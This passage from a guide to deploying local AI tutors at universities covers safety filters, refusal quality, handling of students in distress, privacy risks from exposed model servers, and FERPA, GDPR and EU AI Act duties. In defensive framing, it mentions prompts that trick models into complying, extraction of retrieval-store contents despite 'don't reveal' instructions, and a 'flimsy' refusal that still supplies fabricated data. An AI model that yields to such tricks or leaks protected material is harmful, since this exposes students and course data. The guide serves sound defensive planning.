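| Harmful or abusive request | A student asks for a humiliating poem about a lab partner | Decline, give the reason in a sentence and offer something legitimate |
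| Legitimate question on a sensitive subject | A law student asks how courts define consent in rape cases | Answer at the level of the course |
| Distress or risk of self-harm | A student adds to a regression question that they can't go on | Stop tutoring, show where to get help from a person and alert trained staff |

Some questions, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous, could come from a toxicology student or from someone at risk. The tutor can give both the same answer, which explains how the liver breaks the drug down, leaves out the amounts and includes contact details for support. The student loses little, since the figures are in the textbook.

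Swearing alone belongs to none of the four. If an adult student swears at an integral, the tutor should help with the integral.

### How often problems arise

An early field study found that students wrote far more inappropriate messages than the model did. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) added a short chat about attitudes to learning to a mathematics tutor for middle-school students in four African countries. OpenAI hosted both the model (GPT-3.5) and the main filter, so the system wasn't local. That filter scored every message from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and self-harm.

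Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students sent 54,384 messages. The system flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000, mostly for harassment or sexual content. No reply from GPT-3.5 scored above 0.044, and the researchers found none objectionable. They concluded that designers should treat students' messages as the main moderation problem.

GPT-3.5 was less reliable when a student's message was mildly offensive. The researchers read 48 conversations in which a message nearly reached the filter's limits. In 40 of these, the student needed a caution or correction. The model gave one in 37 of those 40 conversations and ignored the remark or equivocated in the other three.

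Newer studies also found no harmful replies to ordinary schoolwork. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British classrooms checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and flagged none as harmful. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful messages in similar conversations is probably below one in 1,000. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models on science and mathematics questions from Nepal's school curriculum, and all four had perfect scores for avoiding harmful content.

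None of these studies tested a small model on a university's own server. They also covered milder topics than criminal law or the history of eugenics, and fine-tuning may have weakened a local tutor's safeguards. A university should therefore read a sample of its own tutor's replies in the most sensitive courses before relying on these low rates.

### Refusing well

*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) sorts refusals into three grades. For example, a student might ask the tutor to invent measurements for a failed chemistry experiment.

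- A *flimsy* refusal apologises and then describes what typical measurements would look like, so the student gets the data anyway.
- A *standard* refusal says that the tutor can't help with fabricating data. It is safe, but the student still has a failed experiment and a report due.
- An *educational* refusal also explains that other people will rely on the numbers, and a good one goes on to offer help with writing up the failure.

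The last grade is the goal, and a lecturer can include replies that earn it in the training examples or the instructions. These replies should be short, since a student who made a tasteless joke doesn't need a long explanation of ethics.

Jiang and colleagues also found that mid-sized models could be the most vulnerable to prompts designed to trick them into complying. A university therefore can't assume that a somewhat larger model will refuse more reliably.

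After refusing a mildly offensive message, the WhatsApp tutor's program removed it from the text sent to the model, so the model couldn't build on it, then asked the student to continue more appropriately. A local system can easily do the same because its program already assembles the conversation at each turn.

### Filters small enough to run locally

Several current filters are smaller than the tutors they would protect. Their developers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) with recall *R* (the share of harmful messages that the filter flags):

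F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting harmful user messages on two public tests. The figures for GLiGuard come from *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), those for HaloGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), and those for NVIDIA's filter from *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026). The language count for Qwen3Guard is from *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents separate filters for Polish.

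| Filter | Parameters | Languages | What it checks | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | Not stated | Messages and replies | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 119 | Messages and replies | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8B | 46 | Messages | 87.9 | 95.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4B | 46 | Messages | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4B | 12 | Messages, replies and images | 86 | 85 |
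| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 119 | Messages and replies | 86.1 | 88.9 |

Model size makes little difference for this task. The largest Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only about one point higher. HaloGuard's lead is larger, but its developers ran the comparison themselves. They also say most of the harmful messages it seemed to miss were mislabeled in the tests, but they judged this by their own safety rules.

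This version of HaloGuard checks only what the student writes, so it can't catch a harmful reply from the tutor. A university that uses it needs another filter for replies. Checking replies causes the same delay as the second-model check described in "Tying answers to course material".

The filters are fast on data-centre graphics cards. On an Nvidia A100, GLiGuard took 26 to 73 milliseconds per text, depending on length, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took over 400. On the newer H100, Nemotron averaged about 33 milliseconds per text with a custom policy. A laptop will be slower, so the university should time the filter on the machine it plans to use. Memory is less of a problem for the smallest filters, since at 16 bits GLiGuard's parameters take about 0.6 GB and those of the smaller HaloGuard about 1.6 GB.

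Some filters write out their reasoning before they decide, but a local tutor probably doesn't need one that does. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared two filters trained on the same data, one with reasoning and one without, and found that reasoning didn't improve accuracy. At a very low false-alarm rate, the filter without reasoning also caught far more harmful content. Nemotron's optional reasoning raised some scores and lowered others.

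A model can be less accurate in some of the languages it supports than in others. On one multilingual test, Nemotron's F1 score for student-style messages was 84.6 in English but 78.1 in Thai, although its developers trained it on both.

Long texts are another weak point for HaloGuard, whose training examples had at most 1,200 tokens. A student who pastes in an essay will exceed that. Its developers suggest splitting long texts into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks harmful. This keeps each input within the length used in training but raises the number of false alarms. If each window has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a text with four windows has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

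### When a filter blocks coursework

Filters have the most difficulty with harmless questions that contain alarming words, and some university courses consist largely of such questions. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on harmful requests and on harmless ones written to resemble them. The table shows the results for some of these filters on requests based on the Florida Bar's rules for lawyers.

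| Filter | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmless requests wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 59.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 48.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 41.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37.5 | 65.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two of Meta's Llama Guard filters flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones, so they would do more harm than good in a legal ethics course. ShieldGemma flagged nothing, so it raised no false alarms but missed every harmful request. These filters date from 2024 and 2025, and real students' questions would be easier to classify than the test requests, but a lecturer who compared filters only by false alarms or only by harmful requests caught could still pick a very bad one.

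A filter's accuracy also depends on the format of the test. Granite Guardian caught 84.4% of the harmful items about education, the best result of the 19. But when Kang and colleagues added a model's replies to the Florida requests, the share it caught fell from 59.8% to 2.7%. A university should therefore test a filter on text in the same form the tutoring program will send.

Newer filters have lower error rates on academic material, though the tests differ. Nemotron wrongly flagged 3.0% of the questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 6.1% for Llama Guard 4. It did worse on scanned documents, wrongly flagging 6.0% compared with 1.5% for Llama Guard 4. Its developers think this is because forms resemble private records, so a photographed worksheet with names on it might also be wrongly flagged.

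GLiGuard did worse than the largest Qwen3Guard at judging replies on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, scoring 74.3 compared with 92.1. HaloGuard's developers tried to avoid false alarms by pairing each type of harmful request in the training data with a harmless one on the same topic in similar words. The 0.8-billion-parameter version still wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages across seven tests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger version, the HaloGuard report gives a false-alarm rate of 3.5% in its summary and 4.7% in its results.

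A filter that accepts written rules may suit a university better than one with fixed categories. Nemotron can apply a policy supplied with each message. *Shieldstral* (2026), a filter with 3 billion parameters, takes a plain-language question about a text and returns a score. For a forensic medicine course, the lecturer could write a rule saying that descriptions of injuries are normal but requests to harm a particular person are not. The lecturer would then have to test the rule on real questions from the course, because careless wording can let through more than intended.

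### Oak National Academy's safeguards

Oak National Academy, a public body that produces teaching materials for schools in England, has published one of the more detailed designs. Its AI assistant, Aila, helps schoolteachers plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe four safeguards:

1. Instructions tell the model what suits each age group and subject.
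2. A filter checks what the teacher types for attempts to manipulate the model. It withholds such messages, and the system blocks repeat offenders.
3. A separate AI agent rates each part of the lesson as safe, as suitable with guidance, or as toxic. A toxic rating blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts staff.
4. The teacher reviews the lesson before any pupil sees it.

A university tutor has no equivalent of the fourth safeguard, because the student reads each answer as soon as it appears. The automatic checks therefore have to catch more of the problems.

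The middle rating would be useful at a university because it would let a history tutor show a short note before an account of a massacre. A filter with only two labels would have to block the account or show it without a note.

Oak deliberately made its rating agent oversensitive, which is reasonable for five-year-olds. Oak also withholds the teacher's request and Aila's instructions from the agent so that they can't influence its rating, but this means the agent can misjudge a fragment of a lesson. For example, Clark and colleagues say it might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" because of the title alone, even though the finished lesson would cover religious and ethical views that are on the exam syllabus. The same setting would make a tutor nearly unusable for adults studying medicine or war.

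### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose students send 10,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 45 harmful messages, misses 5, and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 244 alerts, or 18%, are correct.

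In general, if a share *p* of messages is harmful, the filter catches a share *r* of those and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*, which the university can't choose. The second row below uses the published error rates of the smaller HaloGuard. The third row uses roughly the rate of flagged messages in the WhatsApp study, and the last row assumes that one message in 10,000 shows a risk of self-harm.

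| Harmful messages in 10,000 | Caught (%) | Wrongly flagged (%) | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 2 | 45 | 199 | 18 |
| 50 | 90.5 | 4.3 | 45 | 428 | 10 |
| 8 | 90 | 2 | 7 | 200 | 3 |
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 0.4 |

A course with 200 students who each ask ten questions a week would produce 10,000 messages in five weeks. Using the figures in the first row, that means about 49 alerts a week. At three minutes each, someone would spend about two and a half hours a week reading them, and most would be false alarms. Twenty such courses would need more than one full-time reviewer. Reviewers who dismiss four in five alerts also start to skim, and may then dismiss a genuine one.

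The simplest remedy is to send fewer alerts to people. If a student asks for an insulting poem, the tutor can decline without telling anyone. The WhatsApp tutor emailed staff only about messages in a few high-risk categories, such as self-harm and threats. It sent one such alert across 54,384 student messages, and that alert was false because the student had used violent language but showed no sign of self-harm.

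A second filter can recheck the messages that the first one flags. If it keeps 95% of the correct alerts and dismisses 80% of the false ones, about 43 correct alerts and 40 false alarms would remain. About half of the alerts would then be correct, but two more messages would be missed. HaloGuard's developers propose using their two models this way. However, two filters trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and the second would then help much less.

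For messages about self-harm, the university should accept more false alarms, because missing a student in distress is far worse than spending three minutes on one who was joking. These alerts need their own queue and threshold, and a reviewer who knows whom to call. One reviewer can easily read seven alerts a day, but someone also needs to be on duty at weekends. If nobody looks between Friday evening and Monday morning, an alert can wait more than 60 hours.

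### When a student is in distress

The published error rates mostly measure how well a filter detects harmful requests and content, so they give little indication of whether it would detect a student in distress. A desperate message may contain neither. For example, "Nothing will matter after Thursday" asks for nothing harmful and has no alarming words. A filter could also flag "this problem set is killing me" because of the word "killing", although it is usually just a complaint.

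The WhatsApp study doesn't settle the matter either, because its only self-harm alert was false and it had no confirmed cases. In an earlier classroom test, the researchers read 100 random conversations and found nothing that the filter had missed, but a sample of that size can't rule out misses in up to about 3% of conversations.

A university can test a filter itself by having counselling staff write 50 messages with faint or clear signs of risk and 50 ordinary complaints about exams, then checking which ones the filter flags. With a filter like Shieldstral, staff could ask directly whether the writer might be at risk of self-harm and choose the score that triggers an alert. Fifty messages are too few to measure the error rate precisely, but enough to reveal a filter that reacts only to certain words.

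The tutor's response should depend on how serious the message seems. If a student says they are stressed about an exam, the tutor can acknowledge it in a sentence, suggest a small first step and mention the counselling service, without sending an alert. If the student mentions suicide or self-harm, or seems unable to stay safe, the tutor should stop the lesson.

When a student seems to be in distress, the program should show a fixed text written by the counselling service, because a small model might invent a phone number or say something careless. The text should give the emergency number, a crisis line that answers at night, and the counselling service's hours.

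Levonian and Henkel's system ended the chat at this point. It told the student that the tutor wouldn't reply until a person had reviewed the message, and that this person might contact them. Levonian and Henkel argue that human review is more ethical than a generated response, but they concede that ending the conversation isn't ideal and suggest connecting the student with a person in the same chat. If a student writes at two in the morning and the tutor doesn't reply until Monday, the wait could feel like another rejection. The contacts should stay on the screen, and the student should be able to return to the coursework later.

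The text must also be truthful about what happens next. If nobody reads alerts at night, the text shouldn't suggest that someone will be in touch soon, because the student may wait to be contacted instead of calling. Staff can contact the student only if the system can identify who wrote the message, which affects privacy (see "Protecting student data and meeting legal duties").

Any filter will classify some distressed students' messages as safe, so every page of the tutor should have a visible link to student support. The link takes almost no work to add.

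### What an offline device can't do

A tutor running offline on a laptop or single-board computer can use a small filter and decline a request, but it can't alert anyone. A link to the counselling website won't open either. On a shared classroom computer, the program may be unable to identify which student is typing.

The most dependable fallback is to store the fixed text on the device, with phone numbers instead of links, since a student without internet access may still be able to call. Someone has to check the numbers before each term, and students abroad need the ones for their own country. A printed card next to a shared device works even if the program crashes.

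If the device is too slow for a second model, a list of words and phrases can trigger the text with the contacts. The WhatsApp tutor used a list of curse words alongside its main filter, partly because teachers and parents can understand a list more easily than a statistical model. A list misses anything phrased indirectly. It will also match a psychology student's question about suicide rates, so the tutor should add the contacts to its answer rather than replace the answer.

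The device could also save an alert and send it once it reconnects. Students would have to know about this beforehand, and the alert should include the time of the message so that a reviewer who receives it days later knows it is old. A late alert may still lead to a useful conversation, but the university can't rely on it in an emergency.

When students use the devices in a classroom or library, a staff member in the room can call for help, which the program can't do. For students working alone at home, the program's first screen should include a notice that nobody at the university reads the messages and that the program can't call for help.

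## Protecting student data and meeting legal duties

If a university runs every part of a tutor itself, no AI company receives the students' questions, so attackers can't steal them from one. A host's promise to store nothing doesn't remove this risk, because attackers can copy prompts as they arrive. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers stole prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such hosts, then removed 125 connections from the group it treats as storing no data.

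The university then has to protect the same messages itself. It also has to check that the tutor is fully local, because some systems that universities present as local or as their own still use outside services.

### Local tutors that use outside services

Katharakis and colleagues call their approach privacy-preserving because the answering models run locally, but their mathematics tutor relied on OpenAI for image descriptions and embeddings. Describing the images was a one-time job that involved no student data. The embeddings are a bigger problem. The program can compare a question with the slides only if the same model has embedded both, so every question has to go to OpenAI. If a student types "I've failed this exam twice and still don't understand eigenvalues", that sentence leaves the campus before it reaches the local model.

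Utrecht University launched its own chatbot in September 2026. *Meer digitale autonomie* (Bergshoeff, 2026) reports that the chatbot uses paid versions of ChatGPT and runs on the university's own servers in Europe. The university's *Disclaimer UU AI-Chat* lists OpenAI, Mistral and SURF (the Dutch IT cooperative for education and research) among the model providers. OpenAI doesn't offer the models behind ChatGPT for download, so "own servers" probably refers to the chat program or to rented cloud machines.

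The University of Amsterdam similarly promised in *UvA launches its own AI chat* (2025) that data would remain within its technical infrastructure. On a more detailed page, the university explains that the chat program removes or replaces identifiers before forwarding the prompt to a model. When the university wrote that page, all the models still ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The university argues that Microsoft supplies only computing capacity and can't see the content.

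A university chatbot hosted by an outside provider may be lawful, and it is probably safer than a free public chatbot, but it relies on contracts and the provider's security. Erasmus University Rotterdam's chatbot uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft servers in Sweden or France. Erasmus Magazine's *In-house chatbot Erudite aims to lure EUR staff away from privacy drama* cites experts who believe the US government could still demand the data from an American company, though this had not happened.

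A fully local system is possible. The University of Bonn's student advice chatbot uses open-weight models on the university's own infrastructure and searches a curated set of university documents, according to Plone Conference's *Sovereign by Design* (2026).

### What leaves the campus, component by component

The chatbot run by GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, offers both local and outside services. GWDG's *Data Privacy Notice* states that its self-hosted models process requests only on its own systems and never store them permanently. If the user picks a model on Azure, GWDG withholds the user's identity but forwards the text unfiltered, including any names in it. Web searches also go to an outside company.

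A university can check its own tutor in the same way.

| Component | What may leave the campus | How to keep it local |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | The whole conversation and the retrieved passages | Remove outside models from the menu |
| Embedding model | Every question and all the course text | Use a local embedding model and embed the notes again |
| Image description | Slides, including any student work on them | Use a local model or write the descriptions by hand |
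| Content filter | Every message, including those from students in distress | Run the filter on campus |
| Web search | Search terms that the model takes from the question | Switch it off |
| Log and backups | Stored conversations | Find out where the backup service keeps its copies |
| Model judge | Conversations that staff want graded | Use a local judge |
| Chat page | The student's network address, if the page loads fonts or statistics scripts from another company | Host those files too |

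The most convincing test of whether a tutor runs entirely locally is to block all outgoing connections from its server and then use every function. Anything that stops working depended on an outside service. Staff should repeat the test after updates, which can add cloud features. Ollama, for example, now lists some models that run in its own cloud, with names ending in ":cloud". A lecturer who picks one would be sending questions out from a supposedly local server. The setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 turns off these cloud models.

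### Servers that anyone can reach

Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default and doesn't require a password. If an administrator changes one setting so that students can connect, and no firewall or login protects the server, anyone on the internet can use it, copy its models or add new ones.

Model servers are often left open to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days, though 36% of them appeared only once. Some were on academic networks. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a broader search for AI services found 36,769 open ones, only 2% of which required a login at the web level. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the number of exposed AI systems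 counted by Censys rose 63% in nine months. None of these figures measure the share of university tutors that are open.

Strangers quickly find language model servers that are exposed to the internet. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that a fraud-detection company put online. The first malicious request came within five hours. About three quarters of all requests only checked what was on the server, such as which models were available, and just 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to write anything.

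Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports on a scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026. Of 7,675 open Ollama servers, 4,209 (54.8%) had signs of outside access in their model lists. On 55 servers, model names contained coded paths to files such as password lists, though this doesn't prove that the attackers obtained the files.

The greater danger to students comes from whatever the server connects to. Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the open servers and suspects that many of these servers work with internal documents. If a tutor's course documents included feedback on last year's essays, an outsider might be able to get that feedback simply by asking the model to summarise it.

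Staff can test for exposure by requesting the model list from outside the campus network, for example over a phone's mobile connection. If the list comes back, the server is open. Putting the server behind a private network or a login page closes it. If Ollama runs in Docker, a common tool for packaging server software, the server can stay open even though ufw, a popular Linux firewall, appears to block it, because Docker's usual port setting bypasses ufw. Cornelißen also advises limiting outgoing connections and updating Ollama, because versions before 0.17.1 have a flaw that exposes memory contents to outsiders.

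### Logs, devices and course documents

Unlike open servers, lost laptops and carelessly shared logs are hard to count from outside, and there seem to be no comparable figures for tutors.

Logs of student conversations become risky mainly when people copy them, for example by exporting a spreadsheet that then stays in someone's email for years. Staff can reduce this risk by analysing the logs on the server, under their own accounts, with downloads switched off. The program should also delete old entries automatically, including those in backups.

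GWDG keeps users' chats only in their browsers, which protects the chats from a break-in at the server but makes their privacy depend more on the security of the device. On a shared classroom computer, the next student might open the program and find the last student's question about a missed exam. Separate accounts would prevent this, as would a program that clears the conversation when the student leaves. If a laptop goes missing, disk encryption keeps the finder from reading its files. A university can also manage devices remotely, as Utrecht University (2024) does for phones and tablets it lends out and for personal ones that people use to access its information.

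Anyone who can question the tutor can potentially get it to reveal any passage in the retrieval store, the database that holds the course passages and their embeddings. GWDG warns its users that everyone with access to one of its document collections can access the knowledge in it. An instruction such as "don't reveal the exam solutions" is weak protection, for the same reasons that instructions to withhold answers often fail. It is safer to give each course its own store and include only what every student on the course may read. When a lecturer deletes a document, the program must also delete the passages it made from that document.

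### Student text inside the model

A fine-tuned model can learn a teaching style from its training examples and also memorise a phone number or an unusual name that appears in them. Delikoura and colleagues note that developers often remove personal details from training data inconsistently or incompletely. It is unclear how often a small tutoring model would repeat such details. The risk probably grows when a detail appears many times or when training repeats the same examples.

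The usual training method doesn't score the model on predicting students' messages, which helps protect their data. But the model does learn to predict tutors' replies, and tutors repeat what students tell them. A reply such as "Don't worry, Maria, many people fail this the first time" reveals both a student's name and that she failed an exam.

The university should de-identify the tutor's replies as well as the students' messages. It can also add an invented name and phone number to the training data, then prompt the trained model with the name. If the model outputs the number, it has probably memorised real details too. Deleting a conversation from the log after training doesn't remove it from the model's parameters. If the university stored its fine-tuning in a separate adapter file, it can delete that file and train a new one without the conversation.

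### Removing names from tutoring conversations

Names are hard to remove from lessons because many of them belong there. A program that deletes every "Riemann" protects a student called Maria Riemann but ruins an explanation of Riemann sums. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, built a system for this problem that runs entirely on local hardware. It works in four steps:

1. Two small models that label words, rather than write text, mark everything that might identify a person. A mark from either model is enough.
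2. Fixed patterns catch details such as email addresses and phone numbers, which the system removes without further checks.
3. A reviewer model receives each remaining candidate with the surrounding messages and the speaker's role, and decides whether to redact or keep it.
4. The system removes what the reviewer rejects, or sends uncertain cases to a person if the institution prefers.

The researchers trained the system on 1,105 hand-labelled conversations from two online platforms that teach mathematics to schoolchildren, and tested it on 100 more from each. Conversations on platform B were on average almost five times as long as those on the other platform. The table shows recall (the share of identifying details that the system found) and precision (the share of its redactions that were correct).

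| System | Recall, A (%) | Precision, A (%) | Recall, B (%) | Precision, B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, Gemma 4 31B as reviewer | 97.8 | 92.6 | 97.7 | 95.2 |
| Four steps, Gemma 4 E4B (4B) as reviewer | 99.4 | 85.9 | 97.2 | 95.6 |
| Four steps, RoBERTa (0.125B) as reviewer | 96.0 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B alone, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 91.3 | 47.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 77.0 | 96.2 | 38.9 | 98.4 |
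| Presidio | 82.4 | 15.3 | 90.6 | 29.9 |
| spaCy | 77.0 | 3.1 | 91.1 | 5.1 |

The large Gemma model found 98% of the personal details on platform B as a reviewer, but only 47% when it searched whole conversations by itself. Conversation length seems to be the main reason. The small Gemma model, working alone and without training, found 54% of the details in conversations under 2,000 characters and 11% in those over 20,000. A lecturer who pastes a long log into a chatbot and asks it to remove the names may therefore get back a file that still contains most of them.

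Presidio and spaCy, two free tools that many institutions could install in an afternoon, by contrast redact too much. If each of the 1,445 messages with personal details on platform B contained one such detail, Presidio would have made about 3,000 wrong redactions in 100 conversations and spaCy more than 24,000, compared with about 70 for the best system. spaCy would have removed most of the mathematics.

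### A missed name or a damaged lesson

Even at 97.7% recall, the system has many chances to miss a detail in a long conversation. If a conversation contains about 14 details and errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.977¹⁴, or 28%. In practice errors cluster. In one conversation, for example, a version of the system missed 10 of the 56 appearances of the same name. Clustering would reduce the share of conversations with a missed name, but one missed name is enough to identify the student.

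Failing to remove a student's name from a file does more harm than removing a harmless word by mistake. The missing word makes an explanation harder to follow, but a researcher can often guess it. If a name is left in, anyone with the file could then learn which student wrote about a panic attack before the exam, and the university can't recall the copies.

This affects the choice of reviewer. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, with 130 conversations in which real students' names appeared alongside names from the lesson, such as characters in word problems. They judge the 31-billion-parameter reviewer the most robust because its F1 score fell by only 0.03. But F1 gives similar weight to missed details and false alarms. On platform A, the large reviewer's recall fell to 89.2%, while the small one still found 97.4% of the details. However, the small reviewer's precision was 41%, compared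 with 89.9% for the large one.

By these figures, switching from the large reviewer to the small one prevents one missed detail for every 16 extra wrong redactions. That is a good trade if the file will leave the university. For staff who study common mistakes on a protected server, the large reviewer's more readable text may be worth the added risk of missed details.

The small reviewer also needs less memory than the large one, 9.5 GB compared with 18 GB. At the speeds the researchers measured on an Apple laptop, the small reviewer would process 1,000 conversations in about 46 minutes, and the large one would take three hours.

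Both reviewers would need new tests on university conversations, because the data came from English-language school mathematics and most of the personal details in it were names. University students also identify themselves in other ways, for example by writing "I'm the only wheelchair user in the Thursday lab". A system that looks for names and contact details would probably miss that sentence, so someone should read a sample before the university shares the file.

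### FERPA

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to universities that receive funds from Department of Education programmes. Its regulations, 34 CFR Part 99, define education records as records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. A tutor log that staff can search by student account is very probably an education record. A conversation stored only on a student's own laptop is not, because the university doesn't maintain it.

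Under FERPA, university students have the right to inspect their records within 45 days of asking and to request corrections. The university generally needs a student's written consent to disclose identifiable information from the records, but not to share it with staff who have a legitimate educational interest. An outside company can count as such staff if it does work that employees would otherwise do, the university directly controls its use of the records, and it uses them only for that work. FERPA therefore doesn't forbid using an outside embedding service, but a lecturer who signs up for one with a credit card has probably not met these conditions.

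In a health or safety emergency, the university may also disclose information to people who need it to protect the student or others. This covers a call to emergency services after a student writes about suicide. The university may release de-identified records without consent only if it has reasonably determined that nobody could identify a student from them, even with other reasonably available information. In a seminar of eight, students may still be identifiable after their names are removed.

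### The GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A log that replaces names with codes is still personal data for a university that holds the key. Article 5 requires the university to collect only the data it needs for its purpose and to keep that data no longer than necessary. The university also needs a legal basis under Article 6. A public university will often rely on its public task rather than on consent, since students may not feel free to refuse if their course relies on the tutor.

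Local hosting simplifies some of these duties. A component that stays on campus needs no Article 28 contract with an outside processor and sends no data to another country. The university must still tell students what it stores, and if the risk to them is likely to be high, it must assess that risk before launching the tutor.

Article 9 gives health information extra protection. The University of Vienna forbids users to enter such data into its Azure-based chatbot (*Data protection*), and Utrecht allows it only with the appropriate privacy documents. A ban reduces careless use, but a student in distress won't stop to read it. The alerts described in "Handling inappropriate content and students in distress" also reveal information about a student's health, so the university must decide in advance which Article 9 exception permits them.

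Students can ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, for its deletion. Deletion is more complicated if a model has been fine-tuned on that data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. If a breach puts people at risk, the university generally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator. If the breach involves a year of conversations on a server left open to the internet, staff could have very little time to work out whose messages a stranger had read.

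### When the EU AI Act treats a tutor as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four uses in education:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

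This list covers a tutor that grades homework but not one that only explains the course material. Tutors that adapt to the student are harder to classify. A program that scores each answer and uses the scores to choose the next topic arguably evaluates learning outcomes to steer learning. The debugging tutor in "Training the model to teach, and checking its safeguards afterwards" comes close to doing the same, because it records what a student has understood before moving on. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

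Under the EU AI Act, a university's duties depend more on the tutor's intended purpose than on its software, so the university can reduce its legal risk by limiting what staff may do with the tutor. Utrecht forbids using its chatbot for admission, fraud detection, emotion recognition, or assessing student work, even without a grade. The Act has banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. A filter that looks for signs of distress in the words a student types should therefore be allowed.

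Fine-tuning a model does little by itself to change a university's role under the Act, which distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer. The provider develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A university that builds a tutor around a downloaded model is normally the tutor's provider, even if it didn't train the model. A university that installs a company's finished tutor is a deployer, but it can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, for example by turning an ordinary tutor into a grading tool.

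The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. If the original amount is unknown, the limit for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take

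6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is about 80,000 times below the limit.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses in education from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). Its later start date, August 2, 2028, is for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, which don't normally cover a course tutor.

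Some duties also apply to ordinary chatbots. Students must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark generated text so that software can recognise it. AI companies increasingly add invisible watermarks for this purpose. Hemmer reports in *UvA onderzoekt gevolgen AI-watermerken voor eigen chatbot* that the University of Amsterdam is studying how they affect its own chatbot. A university that builds its tutor on a downloaded model may have to add the marks itself.

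### Keeping few logs and still finding errors

Keeping no chat logs is the safest way to protect student data, but without any logs a university may never learn about its tutor's mistakes. When a student at the University of Amsterdam deletes a chat, no backup remains, and staff can't request a student's chats, according to the university's *UvA AI Chat* (2025). GWDG keeps the date, user ID and length of each request for a year for billing, but no text from its self-hosted models. Neither arrangement would let staff look through past answers for a recurring mistake.

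The University of Auckland keeps identifiable records of logged-in users' conversations with its AI assistants. Its *AI assistants at the University* says it uses these records only to monitor the assistants' performance, including the accuracy of their answers. The records let staff trace a false answer to the people who received it, but an intruder could also use them to link conversations to users. The University of Bristol's *Privacy & Compliance* warns that anything users enter into Microsoft's Copilot is subject to legal processes, including freedom-of-information requests.

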